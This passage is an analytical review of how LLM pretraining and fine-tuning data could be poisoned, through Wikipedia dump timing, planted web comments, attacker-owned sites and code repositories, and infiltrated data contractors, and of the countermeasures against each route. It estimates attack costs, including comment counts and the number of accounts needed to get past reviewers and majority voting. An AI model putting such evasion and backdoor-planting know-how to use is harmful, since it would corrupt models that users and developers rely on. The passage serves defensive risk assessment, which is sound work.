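The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Wikipedia was easier to poison in 22 of them than in English. Smaller editions finish their dumps sooner and change less in between, which makes the timing easier to predict. Edit limits and bans would reduce these rates too, but datasets in other languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia, so each successful edit has more effect.

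The 6.5% figure also leaves out the fact that an attacker may be able to predict when a dump will reach an article, but not which dump a developer will use. With two dumps a month, developers have 24 to choose from each year. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models trained on Dolma 3, gives March 2023 as the cut-off date for the dataset's Wikipedia text, so later edits could not have reached those models through this source. But an edit that did get into that copy could have stayed there for every developer who reused it, even if Wikipedia's editors quickly removed it from the live page.

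### How much of a dataset comes from Wikipedia

Two published figures give very different impressions of how useful Wikipedia is to an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, through Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues put all of Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. If both were right, the poisonable part of Wikipedia would make up a share of Dolma four times as large as the share all of Wikipedia makes up in Dolma 3.

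Zhang and colleagues got the 0.27% by multiplying the 6.5% by a Wikipedia share of 4.3%. That share is hard to reconcile with the dataset's documentation. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) counts 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks in a total of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. The two sites also make up 0.14% of the documents (6.2 million of 4,367 million). The way text is split into tokens doesn't explain the gap either. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first models trained on Dolma, reports 3.7 billion tokens for the Wikipedia portion with a different tokenizer.

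Repeated sampling might explain the 4.3% figure. Developers sometimes show a model a small, high-quality source several times, which raises that source's share of the training data. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of storytelling in Dolma, gives Wikipedia a sampling share of 4% and attributes its proportions to Dolma itself. But for Wikipedia to make up 4.3% of the tokens, developers would have to repeat it about 30 times for each pass through everything else. The Olmo 3 developers avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Alternatively, someone may have misread 4.3 billion tokens as 4.3%, but no published source shows which explanation is right.

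With Wikipedia at 0.14% of Dolma, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.009% of the dataset, 30 times less than the figure in circulation. The result is even lower for Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues' 0.067% refers to the pool of documents from which the developers drew the final training mix, and *Olmo 3* gives figures for both the pool and the mix.

| Dataset | Wikipedia's share of documents | Wikipedia's share of tokens | 6.5% of the token share |
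|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | not given | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| Dolma, as Soldaini and colleagues count it | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.009% |
| Dolma 3, full pool | 0.067% | 0.040% | 0.003% |
| Dolma 3, training mix | 0.11% | 0.042% | 0.003% |

Wikipedia's share of documents is higher in the training mix than in the pool because the developers kept about two thirds of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents but only about a third of the web pages. They did not repeat Wikipedia overall, as the mix contains 2.5 billion of the pool's 3.7 billion Wikipedia tokens. By contrast, mathematical web pages appear more than four times over.

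Even the last column overstates how much an attacker could contribute. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of articles could be poisoned, but Zhang and colleagues describe this as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, as do Souly and colleagues. The two are the same only if the attacker replaces the entire text of each article, which editors would notice quickly. Suppose the attacker instead adds a passage of about 50 tokens, roughly the length that Graf and colleagues used for comments. The Dolma 3 mix has 4.24 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents. Adding such a passage to 6.5% of them would contribute about 14 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the mix.

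Wikipedia alone looks like a weak route for shifting what a large English model believes about a popular subject. The lowest poisoning rate at which Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation was 0.001% of tokens, about four times higher. For a simple backdoor, the share hardly matters, because 250 documents are a tiny part of 4.24 million, but the attacker still has to make enough edits that survive. About 64% of the pool's Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents ended up in the mix, so the attacker would need about 6,000 edits rather than 3,800. Each edit would also have to hide a trigger and the planted behaviour in text that passes for an encyclopedia article, at least until the dump reaches it. Souly and colleagues' poison samples would stand out, because each contained at least 400 random tokens.

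An edit that makes it into a dump goes through less filtering than a web page does. The Olmo 3 developers removed the formatting from Wikipedia articles and dropped those with 25 words or fewer. Their rules for web pages removed 84.6% of documents, even before duplicates were removed. Zhang and colleagues point out that copies of Wikipedia on other websites could also bring in poisoned text through Common Crawl. Those copies would have to pass the web filters, however.

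Other models have depended on Wikipedia far more. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's language model from 2018, and BERT's multilingual version was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of The Pile, from 2020. Its share fell to 0.04% of tokens in Dolma 3 mainly because far more text was added from elsewhere, so the fall is weak evidence about models for languages with less text on the web.

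### Countermeasures and their price

The simplest protection against split-view poisoning is to publish the content along with the list. Large text datasets now commonly include the content. Soldaini and colleagues released the text of Dolma, and the Olmo 3 developers released their training mixes. FineWeb also contains text that Common Crawl had already captured. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one FineWeb document, a page from a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text, to Common Crawl's archive. The timestamps matched to the second, so the dataset's builders had used the archived copy instead of fetching the page again.

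Buying a lapsed domain therefore doesn't change what people get when they download these text datasets. The new owner can still serve text to future crawls, but that text has to get through the curation pipeline like any other new page. Storage costs and legal problems led maintainers of image datasets to publish lists of links, and still make it hard for them to distribute the images themselves.

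Maintainers who can't publish the images can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards the image if the two don't match, so an attacker who buys the domain later can't get a different image past the check. The maintainer has to compute the hash before the attacker takes over, because an image that was already poisoned when it was hashed will pass.

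Hash checks also throw away many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of CC-3M with a new one from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, which makes the check fail. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the surviving images to guard against domains that held about 1% of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, like those supplied with COYO-700M, tolerate small changes and would keep more of the images. But they offer little security, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash.

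In the 2024 version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that after they contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include cryptographic hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. But a table in the same paper still marks all six as lacking hashes, with a note that the LAION-5B hashes cover only the text of the address and caption. Anyone relying on these hashes should check that they were computed from the images. The three datasets from 2023 came out after the first version of the paper and still had no hashes.

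A published hash protects a downloader only if the downloader checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub had both included hashes for years, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one per dataset verified them. Larger datasets are easier to protect because about three quarters of the requests to their domains came from a single tool, img2dataset, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that checks the hashes. Whether a team turned that option on matters as much to an assessor as which dataset the team used.

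Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by saving articles in random order. The attacker would no longer know when the dump would reach a page, and the edit would have to survive until it did. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If a dump took 24 hours in random order, the share of articles protected would be roughly

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This defense requires little more than a software change and perhaps a slower dump. It works less well against an attacker who uses new accounts to restore each edit after editors remove it.

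Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the dump. But users would get the data a day later, and Wikipedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither measure helps much on pages that few people watch, or against changes that look correct to a human reader.

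Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness and suggested both changes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the dumps. The 6.5% figure depends on the schedule and article order of 2022, so anyone assessing a pipeline that uses recent Wikipedia data should check how the dumps work now. Developers could also protect themselves without waiting for Wikipedia, by comparing their copy with the public edit history and removing any change that editors reverted soon after the snapshot.

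## Placing new text on the web and getting it past the filters

Nearly all the documents in a dataset like Dolma 3 come from ordinary web pages. To reach that part of the dataset, an attacker has to publish something new, whether by writing on other people's pages, setting up their own websites or uploading code to a public repository. A crawler then has to collect the text, and the developer's curation pipeline has to keep it. The chance that one attempt ends up in the final training set is its inclusion probability. The most detailed estimate so far is for comments on web pages.

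### Following a comment into the dataset

Graf and colleagues estimated this probability by simulation, because posting real spam could have harmed the sites and their users. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl for signs of comment software. On pages that had comments, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers promoting a claim, then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

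| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages still left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

A randomly chosen crawled page therefore has an estimated chance of about 0.13% of being included, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate documents, but this made no difference.

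The planted text had little effect on whether a page survived. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a 37-word comment barely changes the score of a long page. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had passed, but survival did not significantly improve. Comments did not have to be true to pass the quality filter, and one that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

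These percentages apply to a single pipeline, and others keep different pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the DCLM filters on the same crawled pages after extracting the text with three different tools. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. DCLM and Dolma 3 use one of these tools, FineWeb uses another and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses the third. Filters also vary by subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes applying learned quality classifiers to English web pages, science and code, but not to mathematics. An outsider who doesn't know a company's pipeline can't tell whether the chance of their text being included is several times higher or lower than 0.13%.

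### How many comments an attacker would have to post

At an overall inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. But about 184,000 of those pages have no comments, and the attacker can skip them with very little effort. On pages that do have comments, the inclusion probability is 3.9%, so the attacker needs to post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues say that automated commenting could reach 100,000 to 1 million pages, which is far more than the attack would need by their own figures.

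An attacker who also skipped non-English pages might need even fewer comments. If nearly all the pages removed by the English filters were in other languages, skipping them would raise the inclusion probability to almost 10% and reduce the number of comments needed to about 2,600. Developers who publish their datasets make this selection easier, because anyone can see which sites passed the filters.

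Other omissions make the attack look easier than it is. The simulation used comments that sites had already published, on pages that Common Crawl had already captured. It doesn't show whether those sites would accept a new comment, or whether a spam filter or moderator would delete it before a crawler returned. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own WordPress installations, set up to allow anonymous comments. If real sites deleted nine out of ten comments before the next crawl, the attacker would need to post 63,000 comments.

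Many sites also require an account to comment. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software accepted comments without one. If that share (23%) also holds for the main sample, an attacker who doesn't want to create accounts would have to search about 820,000 crawled pages to find 6,300 suitable ones. WordPress ran on 85.2% of the pages in this count, so a single change to its default settings could block much of the campaign.

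Graf and colleagues also point out that their 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a ceiling that an attacker would reach only by commenting on every page that has comments. *Olmo 3* reports that Dolma 3 started from 252.6 billion web documents, and 3.4% of that is 8.6 billion, though some of these will be repeat captures of the same page. The 0.13% is also a share of the pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of what remained afterwards. Dolma 3's rules discard most web pages, so the surviving comments would appear in a larger share of the final documents, probably around 1%. No attacker could get close to that ceiling, so the number of comments an attacker can actually post is a more useful guide.

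### Why the type of poison matters

The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of the length Graf and colleagues tested has about 50. If the backdoor depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match those documents, and would have to post over 210,000 to get them. Nobody has tested how many short comments would plant the same backdoor.

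Graf and colleagues sent only natural-sounding questions and answers through their filters, so the 3.9% may not apply to gibberish. Some developers now also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To compare how several kinds of poison fare in this step, Graf and colleagues planted each kind in more than 250 pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

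| Planted text | What had to survive | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger with an answer to a harmful request | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of cases, but a model can't learn the backdoor from them without the trigger. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors of this kind but leaves about two thirds of planted claims in place. The triggers in this test were meaningless strings, which a model is likely to drop when it tidies up prose. Triggers that look like normal text, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues used, might survive more often.

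Some developers also rewrite data specifically to remove poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting each training example with a model that first looks up similar examples in a collection known to be safe. Training on text a model generated from scratch offers even more protection. According to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), less than 0.1% of the text generated by poisoned models contained the poison, even when 40% of those models' training data was poisoned. Attackers don't choose the prompts developers use to generate the text, so the prompts rarely touch on the poisoned subject. The same paper proposes an attack designed to get around this.

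### The effect on trained models

Graf and colleagues ran belief-manipulation experiments that test whether comments that survive filtering would change a model. They pretrained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text in which planted passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then tested each model on 20 new statements for each of three pairs of rival companies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model preferred the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did.

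| Model | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.001%, fine-tuned | 0.01%, fine-tuned | 0.1%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

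The planted passages clearly shifted every base model. After fine-tuning, the shift in the largest model was only 2 to 3 points, and a hundred times more poison made almost no difference. With so few test statements, a shift of that size may be mostly noise. The test also compared the probabilities of prepared statements, so we can't tell from it whether a user would notice the bias in the model's answers.

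The most natural-looking passages, without labels such as "User" or "Q:", worked about as well in the base models. After fine-tuning, the change in the largest model was −0.3 points. An attacker who removes the labels to get comments past filters may therefore lose the small effect that would otherwise have survived fine-tuning.

In these results, belief manipulation also seems to depend more on the amount of poisoned data than on its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate the largest model received 20 times as much poison as the smallest. With about 260,000 poisoned tokens, the 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points. With about 284,000, the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points, even though it had trained on 11 times as much clean text. However, larger models may also learn more from each example.

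The size of a campaign depends heavily on whether the number of poisoned tokens matters or their share of the training data. The lowest poisoning rate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model amounted to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If the number matters, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to be included, at an inclusion probability of 3.9%. If the share matters, reaching 0.001% of Dolma 3's training mix of about 6 trillion tokens would take 1.2 million included comments, and so about 30 million posted ones. In either case, fine-tuning would probably remove most of the effect.

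### Advertisements

Buying online ads probably wouldn't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy them and ad networks place them on other people's pages automatically. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text ads. They found that 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. The ad network fills these only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do when it saves a page.

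Some crawlers do run it, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots now contained an ad, but 75.9% of them displayed it in a separate frame that browsers keep apart from the text of the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray fragments of code, not text from advertisers. The inclusion probability for ads of this kind is therefore close to zero. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers check and insert into their own pages. Their text probably would reach a crawler, but buying them one at a time would be slow.

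### Websites the attacker owns

Attackers who publish on their own site control the whole page, and no moderator can delete it. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, propose spreading small amounts of poison across many such sites for Common Crawl to collect. They considered a test at pretraining scale infeasible, so they fine-tuned six existing models on poisoned examples instead. This did not test whether the sites' text would enter a pretraining dataset.

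*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides better evidence, from protest projects that serve generated text to crawlers. It identified eight public sites that Reddit users had disclosed and searched for their pages in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of generated text from three of the sites and none from the other five. Of those five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only error messages about too many requests, one needed a browser to display its text, one did not appear in Common Crawl's records, and one served ordinary blog posts.

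Owning a website doesn't guarantee that it will be crawled, and even among the three successful sites, the number of documents varied widely. Poison Fountain, a service that generates articles and code with deliberate errors, accounted for only 14 of the documents. Nepenthes, the crawler maze behind the FineWeb document mentioned earlier, accounted for 495. A homemade trap on a blog had 179 captures but only 55 distinct documents, because it reused pages under different addresses. Removing duplicates would eliminate most of its contribution.

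The researchers also ran text from these tools through rebuilt versions of the public curation pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older dataset from Google.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain articles | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
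| Imitation of the homemade trap | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's articles passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary crawled pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. None of the pipelines rejected an article because it was wrong. Most of the rejected articles broke a rule about how many words must contain a letter, and real technical documentation broke that rule even more often.

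Page format mattered a great deal. When the researchers changed one feature of the imitation trap at a time, its survival rate in FineWeb ranged from 0% to 91.9%, even though the text was always incoherent. An attacker with access to a public pipeline could adjust the format until pages passed. This might not work on another pipeline, and DCLM's learned classifier was very hard to get past, even for legitimate text. Only 1.2% of documents already in FineWeb passed the DCLM pipeline.

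The rebuilt pipelines gave a fairly realistic prediction in the one case the researchers could check. Two Common Crawl releases from 2025 contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of those pages reached the published FineWeb dataset. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, which would be about one of the 36. At that rate, getting 250 documents into FineWeb would take over 8,000 captured pages, and Nepenthes had only 511 captures in the first half of 2026. Better-formatted pages would need far fewer captures, but no study has tracked whether text designed to plant a backdoor gets from a live website into a published dataset.

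### Public code repositories

Code goes through different filters, which seem to protect less against this kind of poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran Poison Fountain's code through the pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of code taken directly from GitHub, the largest public code host. In a sample checked by hand, 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code files had defects before filtering, and 65.2% of the surviving files still did. The pipeline tests the form of the code, and nearly all of the defective files were valid programs that did the wrong thing.

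These rates apply only to code in a public repository that the dataset's builders collect. Poison Fountain serves its code from a website, while StarCoder2's developers used repository files. They also selected files by licence and removed near-duplicates, so the attacker would have to publish varied code under a suitable licence. Anyone can open an account and do this without another site owner having to accept the code first.

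Commercial models may already have learned from material that scammers planted on developer sites. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraudulent cryptocurrency service whose operators had spread documentation across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site for sharing programming interfaces. In November 2024, ChatGPT wrote code that sent a user's private key to this service, and the user lost about $2,500.

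To find out how common this was, Chen and colleagues had language models turn the text of known scam sites into ordinary programming requests, and gave more than 265,000 of them to four commercial models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious web address. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce such an address, and tried them on seven newer models. Depending on the model, between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests produced malicious code again. These higher rates don't describe everyday use, because the requests were chosen as a hard test and about a quarter of them mentioned a scam address.

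Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. This is plausible because the models had no access to web search and often produced real scam addresses that the requests had not mentioned. But the researchers inferred it from the models' answers and did not trace any page into a training set. A model can also make up a likely-sounding address that happens to belong to a scammer. The findings are good evidence that poisoned code is a realistic threat, but they do not measure how likely such code is to be included in training data.

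### Crawler blocking and licensed text

Many websites now use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's.

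When sites block AI crawlers, there are fewer pages from which an outsider's comment could be collected. Graf and colleagues' figures already account for sites that blocked Common Crawl, because they sampled pages it had captured. But blocking also removes reliable text that would compete with planted claims. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) checked 4,079 news and misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Attackers will let every crawler into their own sites. If the effect of a false claim depends on how much accurate text the model is also trained on, this trend helps attackers, but no one has measured by how much.

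A crawler that is blocked from a site can still collect copies of its text from other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), researchers took FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and removed the sites that block crawlers. The remaining data still contained long passages from The New York Times that other sites had quoted. Likewise, a developer who blocklists a poisoned site may still collect its text from pages that have copied it.

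Some publishers block most AI crawlers but make an exception for a company that has paid for a licence. Text that comes straight from a publisher should be harder for an outsider to poison, because they would have to get past the publisher's editors or break into its systems. But the company may still train on billions of pages from the open web, and adding licensed text would hardly change the number of poisoned documents among them.

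### Smaller languages

Graf and colleagues warn that developers of models for languages with less text online may be more exposed. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, contains 41 billion tokens. To make up 0.001% of it, an attacker would need about 8,200 comments of 50 tokens to survive filtering, compared with 1.2 million for Dolma 3's training mix. Developers with so little text also have more reason to keep pages that others would discard. *Fine PT-PT Web* added a cleaning step to repair pages its filters would otherwise have rejected.

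The difference is largest for attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data. A smaller dataset doesn't help an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents, and a smaller language also has fewer pages to comment on. Graf and colleagues tested only an English pipeline, so the inclusion probability for other languages is unknown.

### Countermeasures

The most direct defence against planted comments is to remove all comments when extracting text from a page. This would work wherever the software detects the comment section, but it would also discard useful discussion. On a forum, it would remove almost everything, because visitors' posts are the main content. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could instead filter comments separately from the rest of the page. The quality of the article would then no longer help a planted claim pass the filter, although a fluent false claim might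 still pass.

Developers could also give less weight to pages that let people comment without an account, or compare captures of the same page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are genuine, so either measure would penalise a lot of harmless text. The Olmo 3 developers removed repeated passages as well as duplicate documents. Removing repeated passages should catch an attacker who pastes the same comment everywhere, but it won't catch one who has a language model reword the comment each time.

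Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Many already have reason to, since spam annoys their readers. These measures leave every attacker fewer pages to use, whichever dataset they target, but the model developer can't make site owners adopt them.

For self-published text and code, *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends tracking sites that protesters have publicly disclosed, and checking whether code works and whether the functions it uses exist. But a list of disclosed sites omits those that protesters keep secret, and checking every program or factual claim in a web-scale dataset would cost far more than current filtering. Web addresses are easier to check. Chen and colleagues suggest removing training data that contains suspicious addresses, which developers could do with existing databases of scam sites, but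 those databases are incomplete. In their tests, the researchers found 62 scam sites that the maintainers of one major database then added to it.

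## Poisoning by the people who supply labels, answers and feedback

Developers ask contributors for data and often pay for it, so an attacker among them doesn't depend on a crawler finding the text and a filter keeping it, as someone who posts on the web does. The datasets are also small enough for one person to write a noticeable part of them. However, the attacker must get a place on the project and get past whoever checks the work. Souly and colleagues suggest that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, but they acknowledge that the feasibility of this attack is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

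### How developers buy human data

AI companies buy much of this work through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that find coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write prompts and grade model outputs for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. About 30,000 professionals a week work through Mercor, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature.

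The feature follows a former journalist, identified as Katya, through the hiring process. She answered an advert from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor's site. An AI interviewer asked about her CV. To start work, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Her managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client".

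This secrecy hinders attackers, because a worker who doesn't know the client can't choose whose model to poison. The worker may also have little time to do it. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Its next offer was to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Pay depends on the expertise required. Katya's advert offered copywriters at least $45 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. An attacker hired for one of these projects would earn a wage while poisoning the data.

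Large projects split the work between teams. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who uses invented cases to write tasks for a model. Her team has 40 contractors, and a separate team reviews the model's answers. She thinks the whole project employs hundreds of people.

The lists of criteria may be more useful to an attacker than the answers, because a developer can use one list to score many model outputs during training, and a bad criterion would affect all of those scores. AI companies pay professionals to write these lists for work such as financial analysis, because a computer can test whether code runs but not whether an analysis is good. The experiments described below poison answers or ratings, so they don't show how well poisoning the criteria would work.

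A skilled attacker would pass Mercor's interview, which tests skill, even though the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Poor working conditions also make honest mistakes more common, so deliberate ones are easier to hide. A contractor told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while tripling the number of workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US trade union CWA, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' complaints.

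### False identities and paid-for nonsense

People with false identities have probably already worked on training data for leading laboratories. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* reports that five former Mercor employees described suspicions, dating back to November 2024, that North Korean operatives were using stolen identities to pass the company's checks. Some of the suspected operatives reportedly worked on projects for Anthropic and other American laboratories. One former employee recalled a video interview with a candidate who was supposedly working from home but sat in an office full of people wearing identical headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle.

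Mercor fired one of the first suspects, a trusted project lead, after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. A lead can influence a whole team's work more easily than an ordinary worker can. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and now verifies identities through a specialist company, Persona.

The suspected operatives were among Mercor's best programmers, and some worked 80 hours a week. That suggests they wanted wages or information more than a chance to corrupt a model. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa?* points out that they could see what training data the laboratories were collecting, which is treated as a trade secret. But their good work doesn't rule out tampering, because a careful poisoner would also do good work most of the time.

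In another case, the Mercor manager responsible for Anthropic's account reportedly hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor found out after contractors were paid more than it had billed Anthropic. That kind of accounting check would not catch a poisoner who charges the normal rate.

Reviewers have also let through far worse work than a careful attacker would submit. Futurism reports on internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a programme that Scale AI ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was meant to employ experts, but contributors filled it with bad work, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them still got paid. This is good evidence of weak review at the supplier, though Google may have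 discarded the bad data before training.

Scale also managed projects through online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. An attacker who had never been hired could change the instructions in an editable document and mislead every worker who followed them.

These cases make it plausible that a determined attacker could get hired, perhaps several times under different names. None of them involves proven poisoning.

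### How many workers an attack takes

Suppose 500 workers write 100,000 answers for a fine-tuning dataset, or 200 each. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned answers in the dataset needs little more than one worker's output. The fine-tuning backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 samples, less than half of what one worker writes. But writing 250 answers at two hours each would take about 12 weeks of full-time work, and the project might end before then.

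Developers can protect simple labels by having several people label each item and taking the majority answer. Say three workers, chosen at random, label each item, and a share s of all workers are colluding attackers. The attackers decide an item if they hold two or three of its votes, which happens with probability

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³

To control 250 of 100,000 items, or 0.25%, an attacker has to control about 2.9% of the workers, which is 15 of the 500. Without voting, one or two workers would be enough.

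This protection depends on random assignment. If workers can pick their own tasks from a queue, two attackers can choose the same 250 items and outvote the third person every time.

The formula also assumes that honest workers never make mistakes. If each of them independently gets a fifth of the items wrong, a lone attacker wins whenever at least one of the other two voters errs, which is

1 − 0.8² = 36%

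of the items the attacker labels. With three votes per item, each worker labels 600 items, so one attacker would get the wrong answer recorded on about 216 of them. About 62 would have been wrong anyway. Voting therefore works well for labels that people rarely get wrong, such as whether a picture shows a cat, and much less well for judgements on which people often disagree.

Voting doesn't work for written answers, because three people who answer the same question will write three different texts, with no majority among them. The developer would also have paid three times for one example. Reviewers can vote on whether an answer is acceptable, but a poisoned answer may be acceptable by itself. For example, an answer that recommends a certain brand of printer looks harmless unless somebody notices that the same worker recommends that brand every time.

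Review is the main protection against poisoned written answers, and its effectiveness depends heavily on what the company does with a worker's earlier answers after catching a poisoned one. Suppose reviewers read 10% of each worker's answers and recognise a poisoned one half the time, so that each poisoned answer has a 5% chance of discovery. An attacker would get an average of 19 poisoned answers through before the first discovery. If the company dismisses the worker but keeps the earlier answers, the attacker needs about 13 accounts to plant 250 poisoned answers. If it deletes everything the worker wrote, the attacker has to stop using each account before it is caught. The attacker would then do best to submit about 20 poisoned answers per account, which gives each account a 36% chance of escaping discovery, and would need about 35 accounts.

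Deleting a dismissed worker's answers takes very little effort, but the developer needs a record of who wrote each one. That record can easily get lost when answers pass through several companies before reaching the developer.

### Poisoned preferences

Annotators who supply preference data have less direct control over the language model. Their choices usually affect it only through a reward model, which learns to predict those choices and then scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

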